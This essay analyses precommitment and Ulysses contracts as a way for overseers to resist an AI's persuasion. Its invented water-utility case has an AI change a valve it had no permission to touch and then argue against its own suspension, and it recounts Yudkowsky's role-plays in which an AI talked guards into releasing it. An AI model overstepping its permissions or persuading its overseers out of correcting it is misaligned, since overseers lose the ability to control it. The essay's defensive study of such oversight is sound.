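# Precommitment and Ulysses contracts as protection against in-the-moment persuasion by an AI

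## What a Ulysses contract is and what it would protect

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The best-known modern use is in psychiatry, where some patients, while well, sign directives asking for treatment in a later crisis even if they refuse it then. Economists and philosophers treat it as a form of precommitment, the practice of restricting one's own later choices.

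Artificial intelligence may give Ulysses contracts a new use. A principal, the person or organisation that an AI serves, normally keeps the authority to order it to stop, reverse or correct what it is doing. That authority does little good if the AI can talk the principal out of using it. An AI that converses can tell the person about to give an order why that particular order would be a mistake. This is in-the-moment persuasion, influence exerted in conversation while someone is deciding or just before. A principal who expects it might try to settle the decision before hearing the arguments.

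### An invented case: the water utility

A hypothetical water utility uses an AI to run its pumps. The director can suspend the AI and have human operators run the pumps by hand. In April she resolves to suspend it if an audit ever finds that it acted outside its permissions. In June an audit finds that, over a weekend, the AI changed the settings of a pressure valve it had no permission to touch, though nothing burst.

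The director asks the AI what happened, and it makes a good case. It says that the valve was sticking and that the change kept up the pressure at a hospital. It adds that the operators have not run the pumps by hand for fourteen months and that a heatwave is due on Wednesday. It proposes staying in service under closer supervision until the heatwave passes. Any of this might be true, and the director can check at most one or two points before the evening. After an hour she no longer wants to suspend the AI.

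She would be equally convinced whether an honest report had just saved the city from a bad decision or the AI had escaped correction by picking the true and half-true claims that would persuade her.

### The Sirens episode

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens before he sails. She says that no man who approaches them unaware and hears them ever gets home, and she tells him that the crew must row past with wax in their ears. Odysseus may listen, provided that the men first tie him hand and foot to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they are to tie him tighter. He repeats these instructions to the crew before they reach the island.

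Near the island the wind drops and the men start rowing. Odysseus softens the wax and fills their ears, and they tie him up. When the ship is within shouting distance, the Sirens start to sing and call him by name. They claim to know all that happened at Troy and all that happens on earth. In Samuel Butler's prose version of Homer's *Odyssey* (1900), they promise that a man who listens will go on his way "not only charmed, but wiser". Odysseus wants to hear more and signals with his brows for the men to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tighten the ropes. When the island is behind them and the song has faded, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

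This story already contains most of what a modern Ulysses contract has to specify. Circe warns Odysseus while he is far out of earshot of the Sirens, so they have not influenced his decision. The approach to the island is the trigger, the event described in advance that brings the commitment into force. The crew are the enforcers, who carry out the commitment when Odysseus objects, and the song cannot sway them because they cannot hear it. He has ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begs, so they know to treat his begging as a sign that the danger has arrived and not as a new instruction. The commitment also has release terms, the conditions under which it ends. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears knew that the singing had stopped, but presumably they went by the ship's position, which Odysseus could not change by pleading.

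The same book of the poem contains a commitment that failed. The sun god's cattle graze on the next island, and Circe has warned that harming them means ruin. Odysseus makes his men swear to leave the cattle alone, and they keep the oath while the food lasts. After a month of contrary winds, it runs out. While Odysseus is away and asleep, Eurylochus (the same man who tightened the ropes) tells the others that starving is the worst way to die. He proposes that they sacrifice the best of the herd and promise the god a temple, and says that if the god sinks them anyway, drowning is quicker. The argument is reasonable enough, and the men agree. Zeus sends a storm that drowns them all. The oath had left the men free to listen to Eurylochus and act on what he said, so he only had to change their minds.

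### Precommitment, and what it is not

Two economists gave the idea its modern form in the mid-1950s, working on quite different problems. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took lines from the Sirens episode as his epigraph. He imagined a person who draws up the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of goods over time, and asked whether that person will stick to the plan when free to reconsider it. At date $\tau$ the person picks the consumption path $C(t)$ that maximises

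$$\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction felt at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is the weight it gets, which depends on how far away $t$ is from the present. As the present moves forward the weights move with it, and yesterday's best plan is generally no longer the best. Strotz showed that the plan survives reconsideration only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$, so that each further year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion.

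Suppose a person gives satisfaction a weight of 1 today, 0.5 in a year and 0.4 in two years. Offered 10 units in one year or 15 in two, the person compares 5 with 6 and chooses to wait for the 15. A year later, the 10 units are available now and weighted at 10, while the 15 are a year away and weighted at 7.5, so the person reverses the decision and takes the 10. If each year of delay instead multiplied the weight by a constant $k$ of 0.8, the person would compare 8 with 9.6 at the start and 10 with 12 a year later, and would wait both times.

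Strotz described two options for someone who foresees the reversal. One, which he called consistent planning, is to give up the ideal plan and choose the best plan they will actually follow. The other is precommitment, which means binding their later conduct "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for their future self if they misbehave.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, discusses people who bind themselves to influence someone else. In his example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, and a seller who knows this can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it. The director is more like Strotz's saver, whose commitment works without anyone else knowing about it. She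 wants to govern her own conduct in June, whether or not the AI ever learns how she arranged it. One of Schelling's footnotes is closer to her case. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could not give in to the driver's threats. Schelling had threats in mind, but the ticket protects equally well against a driver who tries to win the officer's sympathy.

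The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the episode the standard example, defined commitment in terms of options. As Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) states his definition, a person commits herself by acting now so that she will have fewer alternatives later than she otherwise would, where binding herself is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without it. This leaves out Strotz's penalties, which make an option less attractive without removing it. It is more useful here to cover both, and define a precommitment as an act now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that a later choice goes as one now wants.

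By that standard, the director has made a plan but has not precommitted to anything. A plan still has some value. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that a plan rules certain options out of consideration, and that a rational person does not reconsider them unless new information turns up. But the AI can offer her new information, or something that looks like it.

Telling the board in April that she would suspend the AI would have turned the director's plan into a promise. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, who can release the person who made it, so if the AI convinced the director not to suspend it, she would only need to convince the board. Telling the AI, in the hope of deterring it, would have been a threat. A threat has already failed by the time anyone has to carry it out, and in the cases that interested Schelling, the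 person who made it then has no incentive to go through with it. The plan, the promise and the threat all leave her in June with every option she had in April, and none of those options is less attractive unless her reputation is at stake. She would need willpower to carry out a plan in June, whereas *Ulysses' will*, a paper on self-control and external constraints, describes tying oneself to the mast as a proper exercise of self-control but not as willpower.

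A Ulysses contract is one kind of precommitment. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling mentions people who give a trusted friend the authority to police their cigarettes. This is a Ulysses contract, and its strength depends on how well the friend resists the smoker's pleas. Schelling also mentions a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and served nothing else at noon. Ordering lunch this way is a precommitment but not a Ulysses contract, since the diner has nobody to plead with unless the kitchen staff are willing to make exceptions.

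### Three reasons to bind oneself

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster lists what people want protection from when they restrict their own freedom: passion, preference change and time-inconsistency. He says they can do this by removing options, making them more burdensome to choose, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves from knowing about them. His list of reasons doesn't include good arguments, although these can also change a preference. For the director's purposes, it helps to sort the reasons instead by what will have gone wrong with the later self.

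The most familiar reason to make a Ulysses contract is foreseen weakness of will. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing that this time is the last, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. He may still think he should quit, so someone who locks his cigarettes away may be acting on a judgement he still holds, even while he tries to get at them.

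The case is different when a person foresees losing capacity, because the later self may have no considered view to override. Schelling's mildest example is a person with hives who wears mittens to bed, because nobody can resolve not to scratch while asleep. Psychiatric directives are for the grave cases. It can be very hard to judge when a person has lost capacity, but someone else can at least examine the question using evidence other than the person's decision itself.

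Neither of these grounds applies to foreseen persuasion. The director in June is awake, sober and competent, and she is acting on her best judgement. Verbeek isolates this case by retelling the myth with Ulysses as a commuter who passes a bar on his way home to Penelope. This Ulysses expects to change his mind without weakening or losing his reason. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, going into the bar would then be rational. Verbeek answers that Ulysses has grounds for deciding early if he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make at the door, even if he is not certain that it will be wrong. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that older boys do not. Mark also foresees a change of mind, but he should not bind himself, because he has no reason to think that his older self will judge badly.

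The director does have reason to distrust her change of mind. It will come out of a conversation with the system she is deciding whether to suspend, which will supply most of the facts, and she won't have enough time to check them. But these reasons cannot help her tell good persuasion from bad while it is happening, because a flawed argument will persuade her only if she doesn't see the flaw.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that one such suspension in ten would be a mistake, and that the AI wins her over 95 percent of the time when suspension would be a mistake and 80 percent of the time when it would be right. Then her being persuaded raises the probability that suspension is a mistake only from 10 percent to about 12, so her feeling sure is almost no evidence of a mistake. Now suppose that the AI could win her over only 5 percent of the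 time when suspension was right. Her being persuaded would then raise the probability to 68 percent, and in those cases a contract that held her to April's decision would usually hold her to a mistake.

The economists' simple case for binding fails when a person may learn something new before acting. Strotz specified that his spender abandons the old plan without having learned anything more about the future. Only the weights on present and future spending have shifted, so the spender loses no information by precommitting. Under uncertainty, Strotz thought, people will give something up to keep their options open, and he took this to be why precommitment is not more common. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) models both pressures together. People who expect to learn something relevant about their own tastes value a larger set of choices, while people who expect temptation value a smaller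 one. The best compromise in the model always includes a minimum level of saving and can leave the saver free to choose above it. The model treats the news and the temptation as separate, but the director gets both in the same message. The hospital's water pressure may be the fact she most needs to know and also the one most likely to lead her astray.

To work under those conditions, a binding would have to come into force at the right moment and hold against a capable director who has reasons and wants it undone. A binding that did both could still be a bad one. A Ulysses contract is meant to protect a person's autonomy by keeping the decision in the hands of the person who made it. But if the AI is right about the heatwave, the contract holds a clear-headed director to the opinion she had two months ago, when she knew less. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks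 his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The director faces a harder question about any contract she might sign, which is when it would take away the autonomy it was meant to protect.

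## Deciding whether to bind at all

Binding leaves the director worse off every time the AI turns out to be right. She should accept that only if the AI is likely enough to talk her out of a suspension the city needs, and leaving it in charge would then do enough damage. So before drafting anything, she needs a rough idea of how persuasive the AI could be and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

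### How well AI systems persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans persuaded 6,923 people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, without knowing which it was, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the shift in ratings relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

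The human persuaders had plenty of help. Besides 132 ordinary survey workers, the researchers recruited 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Cash prizes went up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

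| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's margin over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers also estimated each individual persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

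The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

How participants handled false claims matters more to the director than any of the margins. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants changing their minds, and just as strongly associated with their feeling that they had learned a lot.

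None of this measures how easily an AI could talk an official out of a correction. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers. They had no duty to get the answer right, had not committed beforehand to an answer, and could do little harm by being wrong. The director differs in all three respects, and each difference might make her harder to persuade. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

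On the other hand, the participants could draw on what they already knew about British politics, while the director gets most of her facts about the valve from the AI. Her sense of duty could even work in the AI's favour, since she is responsible for the hospital's water and has to take a warning about it seriously. Neither the 48 percent nor a figure close to zero is a sound estimate of her chance of giving in.

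### A rule for the decision

Let $p$ be the chance that suspending the AI would be a mistake. Let $C_1$ be the loss from a needless suspension and $C_2$ the loss from failing to suspend when the city needs it. Let $a$ be the chance that the AI talks the director out of suspending when suspension would be a mistake, and $b$ the chance that it does so when suspension is needed.

If she binds herself, she always suspends, and her expected cost is

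$$pC_1.$$

If she listens first, her expected cost is

$$p(1-a)C_1+(1-p)\,b\,C_2.$$

The first term covers the needless suspensions that go ahead because the AI was right but failed to convince her. The second covers the needed suspensions that she drops. Subtracting one total from the other shows that binding is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,b\,C_2>p\,a\,C_1,$$

or in words, when she expects to lose more through bad persuasion than she expects to gain through good persuasion.

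Suppose that 30 percent of suspensions would be mistakes ($p=0.3$), and that when the AI is right it convinces the director nine times out of ten ($a=0.9$). A needless suspension costs £1 million in overtime, burst pipes and low pressure. Leaving a system in charge that has started to ignore its permissions costs £10 million. Binding then costs £0.3 million on average, while listening costs £0.03 million plus £7 million times $b$, the chance that the AI convinces her when it is wrong. Binding is cheaper once $b$ passes about 3.9 percent, which is a low threshold. Even if duty, expertise and prior resolve cut the 48 percent that Hackenburg and colleagues observed to a tenth, $b$ would be 4.8 percent, still slightly above the threshold.

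Now suppose the order is to close the main that feeds the city, and the two costs are swapped, so that closing it needlessly costs £10 million and failing to close it when necessary costs £1 million. Binding now costs £3 million. Listening costs £0.3 million plus £0.7 million times $b$, which is at most £1 million, so listening costs less than binding at every value of $b$. (If $b$ were above about 57 percent, never closing the main would cost even less.) The director should therefore bind herself over the first order but keep an open mind about this one, even though she faces the same AI.

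With $p$ and $a$ as before, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs:

| Cost of a missed correction for each £1 of needless correction | Binding wins when $b$ is above |
|---|---|
| £10 | 3.9% |
| £5 | 7.7% |
| £2 | 19% |
| £1 | 39% |
| £0.50 | 77% |
| £0.10 | never |

A contract can pass this test even if it holds the director to a mistake in most of the cases where it changes her decision. In the earlier example, one suspension in ten would be a mistake, and the AI, with $a$ at 95 percent and $b$ at 5, was right in 68 percent of the cases where it persuaded her. At the original costs, binding still comes to only £0.1 million, compared with £0.455 million for listening, because each needed suspension she drops costs as much as ten needless ones. Two or three unnecessary suspensions therefore don't show that the contract was a bad idea.

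The gap between $a$ and $b$ measures how well the director can tell good advice from bad. If there is no gap, the AI's success in convincing her is no evidence about whether its advice is good, and she may as well skip the conversation and compare $(1-p)C_2$ with $pC_1$. The accuracy finding in Hackenburg and colleagues is a reason to fear that the gap is narrow, but it is probably not zero. An AI that is right should be able to make more claims that hold up when the director calls the hospital, and she has time for one or two such calls.

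### Whether information can hurt

An obvious objection is that the director can hear the AI out and still suspend it. Listening seems to add information without taking away any option, so it shouldn't leave her worse off.

The statistician I. J. Good gave this objection its mathematical form in a three-page note in 1967. He considered someone who has to choose between several acts and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof step by step. Let $H_i$ be the possible states of the world, $E_k$ the possible results of the observation, and $u_{ij}$ the value of act $j$ in state $i$. Good showed that

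$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

A person who sees the result before choosing can pick the best act for that result, while a person who chooses beforehand must pick one act to cover every result. Choosing afterwards cannot do worse, because the person is still free to pick the same act every time. It does strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result.

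The theorem holds for the director's numbers if she reasons as Good assumed. Suppose that $b$ is 50 percent and that in June she notices that the AI has convinced her. She knows that it convinces her 90 percent of the time when it is right and 50 percent of the time when it is wrong, so she calculates that the chance that suspension is a mistake has risen from 30 percent to only 44 percent. Leaving the AI running would cost her an expected £5.6 million and suspending it £0.44 million, so she suspends it and has lost nothing by listening. If $b$ were 1 percent, the same reasoning would raise the chance to 97 percent. She would then leave the AI running, and listening would cut her average cost from £0.3 million to £0.1 million.

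When binding is better than listening, it is because the director would act on her new conviction instead of discounting it. Under the rule, she should bind herself exactly when she would still want to suspend if all she knew was that the AI had talked her out of it. She would not need a contract if she could make that calculation with the AI's case fresh in her mind, but with a contract she can make it in April.

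In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains what the proof assumes. Making the observation must not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Costello is asked for the last time whether it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The person must also be certain that they will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to have a worm put in his brain by his captor, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to refuse the experiment, even if it is free.

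The director's conversation fits none of these assumptions well. It takes an hour, and the AI, which has just exceeded its permissions, is still running the pumps during that time. Picking the most convincing arguments is much milder than controlling her mind, but she has little reason to be certain that she will weigh what the AI tells her correctly. She would have to account for both the hospital's water pressure and the AI's choice to bring up the hospital.

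Skyrms also shows how little the theorem needs. The new information need not be a definite proposition, and the person need not know what form it will take. They must only regard the coming change of mind as genuine learning, which he expresses as

$$\mathrm{PR}(q\mid \mathrm{pr}_f=\mathrm{pr}^*)=\mathrm{pr}^*(q).$$

Here $\mathrm{PR}$ stands for the person's probabilities now and $\mathrm{pr}_f$ for their probabilities after the experience. In April, the director can ask herself, "If I end up 90 percent sure in June that suspension is a mistake, how likely do I think it is now that I will be right?" If her answer is 90 percent, Good's theorem applies and she shouldn't bind herself. If it is 44 percent, she is predicting a change of mind that she does not regard as learning, and the theorem gives her no reason to stay open to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*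 describes the same distrust in people who limit the money they take to the bar because they expect their judgement to be poor later in the evening.

### When the persuader chooses the evidence

Good's observer studies nature, so no one is trying to influence what the observer concludes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what happens when the observation is designed by someone who wants a particular conclusion. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the results in full.

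The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Since 70 percent of defendants are innocent, those incriminated include equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, each making up 30 percent of all defendants. An incriminating result therefore makes the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she is perfectly rational, knows that only 30 percent are guilty, and fully understands what the prosecutor is doing.

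The judge decides correctly 70 percent of the time, just as she would have by acquitting everyone. So the information hasn't harmed her, as Good's theorem requires, but all of its benefit has gone to the prosecutor.

The same calculation is less gloomy for the director. Because a missed suspension costs ten times as much as a needless one, she should leave the AI running only if she is at least 91 percent sure that suspending it would be a mistake. An AI that always convinces her when it is right and can design the evidence as it likes could mislead her in at most 4.3 percent of the cases where suspension is needed. If it tried to mislead her more often, her confidence on hearing its case would drop below 91 percent and she would suspend it. At the 4.3 percent limit, listening costs her £0.3 million, the same as binding. So even the best possible persuader can make listening worse than binding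 only if she is more easily persuaded than the evidence warrants.

This assumes that the listener doesn't mind spending time listening. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) extends the model to persuasion that takes time, and there the prosecutor's strategy fails. The listener gains nothing from it even if she doesn't mind spending the time, so if she minds at all, she does better to decide immediately. However little she minds, the model has an equilibrium in which she trusts the persuader so little that she never listens. Even a perfectly rational director might therefore skip the conversation with the AI, simply because she can expect a skilled persuader to leave her no better off after an hour of listening.

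A listener can also try to recover some of the value by committing in advance to be harder to persuade. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) describes a regulator who is about to meet lobbyists for an industry with a tax break. She wants to keep the tax break only if companies would leave the country without it, and there is a 30 percent chance that they would. The lobbyists can commission any study they like but must report the results truthfully. As with the judge, they get their way 60 percent of the time, and she is right 70 percent of the time whether or not she meets them.

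Suppose she now promises publicly to end the tax break. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and she loses 0.5 in reputation if she breaks the promise. She will then keep the tax break only if she is at least 75 percent sure that she should, so the lobbyists have to commission a better study. As a result, she decides correctly 90 percent of the time. But she also breaks her promise 40 percent of the time, losing 0.5 each time. Her average loss is therefore 0.2, which equals her gain from the better decisions.

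Tsakas and colleagues prove that whenever the cost of giving in is fixed, raising it improves the information the regulator gets but leaves her payoff unchanged. Her payoff rises if she also gets even a tiny reward for holding firm, or if the cost is random, for instance because she has asked for legal advice that might or might not forbid the tax break. With the best choice of random cost, the lobbyists have to tell her everything. The published version, *Resisting persuasion* (2021), considers only costs, not rewards, and also finds that random costs can help her while fixed ones cannot.

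A fixed cost cannot help the regulator, but it can help the country, which gets the right decision 90 percent of the time instead of 70 while she alone bears the cost. Likewise, if the director would personally lose face by backing down, the city could gain from a promise that doesn't benefit her.

In *Information Bargaining* (2025), the listener sets her terms first. She can announce, for example, that she will ignore the persuader unless the information he offers leaves her at least as well off as him. He then has to offer her more to get any cooperation.

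These models give the director a reason to bind herself that Strotz's model of savers did not, but it applies only if the AI knows about the commitment and can respond with better evidence. They also give her a reason not to rule out being persuaded at all, since lobbyists would have no reason to commission a good study for a regulator whom no study could sway. A demanding standard helps her if a truthful persuader can still meet it.

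The director should not rely too heavily on a high bar for evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model and in the regulator's case, the persuader designs the test but cannot lie about the result, whereas the director's AI writes its own account of what happened at the valve. The model also requires the listener to know every possible state of the world and its odds. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post that applies the model to persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that listing the possible states will be practically impossible in most cases. A high bar is useful mainly where someone other than the AI can check whether it has been met.

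### Refusing to hear arguments

So far the director has allowed a 30 percent chance that her April decision is wrong. A bolder argument for not listening assumes that she is right. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it as a paradox in a 1972 lecture, and *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) reconstructs it from the version he eventually published. Suppose a woman knows that some proposition is true. If it is true, any evidence against it is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion. She can see this, so she knows that any evidence against the proposition is misleading. Above all, she wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one. She should therefore resolve now that no future evidence against the proposition will influence her.

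Each step seems sound, but the conclusion seems to justify closed-mindedness. In the best-known reply, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that new evidence can change what a person knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver knows that her car is in the car park, and so knows that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Then a reliable colleague tells her that he saw a car just like hers being towed. On Harman's view, she no longer knows where her car is, so she no longer knows that the report is misleading and cannot dismiss it on that ground.

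Kripke accepted Harman's point about evidence that has already arrived, but answered that he had been talking about a resolution made in advance, which might include steps to avoid ever meeting the evidence. This is close to what the director has in mind, and Kripke added that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends the strategy for anything a person really knows. An airport guard who knows that a passenger is unarmed has no need to screen him, and insisting on it would be rule worship. The philosopher Bob Beddor uses Good's theorem to reach the opposite conclusion. If it is irrational to ignore free evidence, and irrational to intend to do something that one can foresee will be irrational, then nobody can rationally intend to avoid counterevidence. But this argument depends on the assumption that evidence is free and that the person will handle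 it well.

Jeremy Fantl gives a fuller defence of not engaging in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For him, being open-minded towards an argument involves being willing to lose confidence if every step seems compelling and one can't find the flaw. Fantl denies that people are always obliged to be this open-minded. A person can know that an argument is misleading without being able to say where it goes wrong, as most people do when they see an apparent proof that one equals two. He thinks that lacking expertise can help someone keep this knowledge, because an amateur's failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that the argument has none. Fantl holds that people shouldn't engage open-mindedly with an argument they know is misleading, and that sometimes they shouldn't engage at all, since arguing with no intention of changing one's mind can be manipulative or pointless.

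The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar policy from a humbler starting point in his essay "Epistemic learned helplessness" (2019). He read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and was convinced, then read a rebuttal and was convinced by that, and so on through several rounds. He concluded that in fields he did not know well, a clever writer could convince him of almost anything, so his being convinced was almost no evidence that an argument was right. In terms of the decision rule, his $a$ and $b$ were nearly equal. He therefore decided to keep to the established view in such fields and disregard the arguments.

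Alexander claims to know something about himself, rather than to know that Velikovsky is wrong in a way that makes counterarguments irrelevant. This kind of claim gives the director a stronger basis for binding herself than Kripke's reasoning does. In April she doesn't know that suspension will be right in June, since the audit has not happened yet, but she can reasonably claim to know that a one-hour conversation with the AI is a poor way of finding out.

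All these defences would protect a false belief just as well as a true one. People act on what they think they know, whether or not they actually know it. Biro, in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, makes this the key to the paradox, arguing that what a person thinks they know governs how they treat evidence. The philosopher Michael Veber similarly warned that a person who adopts a rule of disregarding misleading evidence will end up disregarding evidence that only seems misleading. A director who felt sure that the AI was safe could resolve on the same grounds never to read another audit. Even Alexander's more modest policy would preserve any errors in the view that he or the experts held when he stopped listening.

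I. J. Good's assumptions don't solve this problem, because someone with a false belief can also correctly think that they are bad at weighing arguments. The decision rule does better because it requires the director to assign a probability to being wrong, and to keep listening when being wrong would have serious consequences. Kripke's dogmatist has to protect the belief itself, so any error in it stays hidden. The contract fixes only what the director does, so in June she can think that the AI is probably right about the valve, write that in the log for the board, and still suspend the AI.

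The director can still be dogmatic in her choice of numbers. If she puts $p$ at 1 percent instead of 30, binding is the better choice as soon as $b$ passes about 0.1 percent, and she can justify nearly any contract. So she shouldn't be the only person to estimate $p$. She could ask an engineer who opposed having a contract to go through the utility's past audits and count how many alarming findings turned out to be harmless. The resulting figure may be rough, but it wouldn't depend on how confident she feels.

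She can also limit $C_1$, the cost of a needless suspension. The AI's best arguments in June, the heatwave and the operators' lack of practice, both concern this cost. If they raised it to £10 million, the same as the cost of a missed suspension, the threshold for binding would rise from 3.9 percent to 39 percent, and the case for the contract would be in real doubt. A manual drill every three months would keep the cost down and remove the argument about lack of practice before the AI could use it.

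With those estimates in hand, the director decides to bind herself on suspension and on nothing else. She writes the first clause:

> If an audit finds that the AI has acted outside its permissions, I will suspend it, even if I have come to think I should not. This commitment covers only suspension, which the utility can reverse, and not closing a main or any other order that could do as much harm as the AI. The operators will run the pumps by hand for one full day every three months.

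## Choosing what to bind: the answer, the conversation or the authority

The director's first clause states what she will do, but only her own resolve holds her to it. Her options for binding herself, from weakest to strongest, are to write down her judgement before she hears the AI's case, limit how much of the case she hears, fix her answer so that the case cannot alter it, or give the decision to someone who never hears it. Each stronger option protects her better from a bad argument but also makes it harder to act on a good one.

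### Resolve and warnings

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, ran two role-plays to test whether resolve is enough to resist persuasion. He played an AI confined to a computer, and for at least two hours he chatted by text with a guard who could let it out. The guard could make any resolution beforehand, however firm, and would win $10 or $20 by keeping the AI in. Both guards had doubted that any AI could persuade them, and both let it out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, played for thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two.

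Three wins in five games are poor evidence about the director's chances. The players keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can check why the guards gave in. Yudkowsky was the only persuader and chose whom to play, and no guard had anything real to protect. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His reports, if accurate, show that firm resolve sometimes fails, but not how often.

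The rules he wrote after the second game also exclude any safeguard stronger than the guard's own resolve. The guard must keep talking and decide alone, without consulting friends. If the guard asks for a week to think, the players pretend that the week has passed. A real principal can stop talking, consult friends or take the week.

The director expects the AI to argue, and this forewarning might strengthen her resolve. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments on people who knew that a persuasive message was coming. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, the warning reduced persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the participants. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic affected them directly, as with an exam their university was about to introduce, and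 made practically no difference when it did not.

That is encouraging for someone responsible for a city's water, but the benefit of a warning disappeared in three studies that gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message. Warned people were also still persuaded to some extent. In seven studies, those who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

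Warnings can backfire before the message arrives. In 20 studies, people who expected a message had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards it, and 0.71 when they expected it to come from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people change their views early to avoid feeling gullible later. When the topic mattered to participants, they moved away from the message instead, so the director should probably worry more about distraction.

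A bigger problem is that warnings seem to make people stubborn rather than discerning. Wood and Quinn attribute the resistance to biased thinking, with warned people looking for objections and for reasons to keep their own view. They found no significant evidence that the effect depended on the strength of the message's arguments. With the losses and odds assumed earlier, binding is the better choice unless the AI is at least 23 times as likely to convince the director when it is right as when it is wrong. A warning that halved both chances would reduce what she loses by listening, but it would leave that ratio unchanged, and she would still lose less by binding.

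### Writing the judgement down first

A written judgement gives the director a record to hold to. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested this on 101 students who had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Each student also learned the answers of three supposed fellow students, who all gave the same wrong answer on 24 of the 36 trials. In one version, these others were accomplices in the same room. In another, the student sat behind a partition and saw their supposed answers as lights that an experimenter controlled. Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others thought.

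| How students recorded their own answer | Times they gave the group's wrong answer, anonymous | Same, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| On a pad they wiped after each trial | 3.90 | not tested |
| On an unsigned sheet they threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
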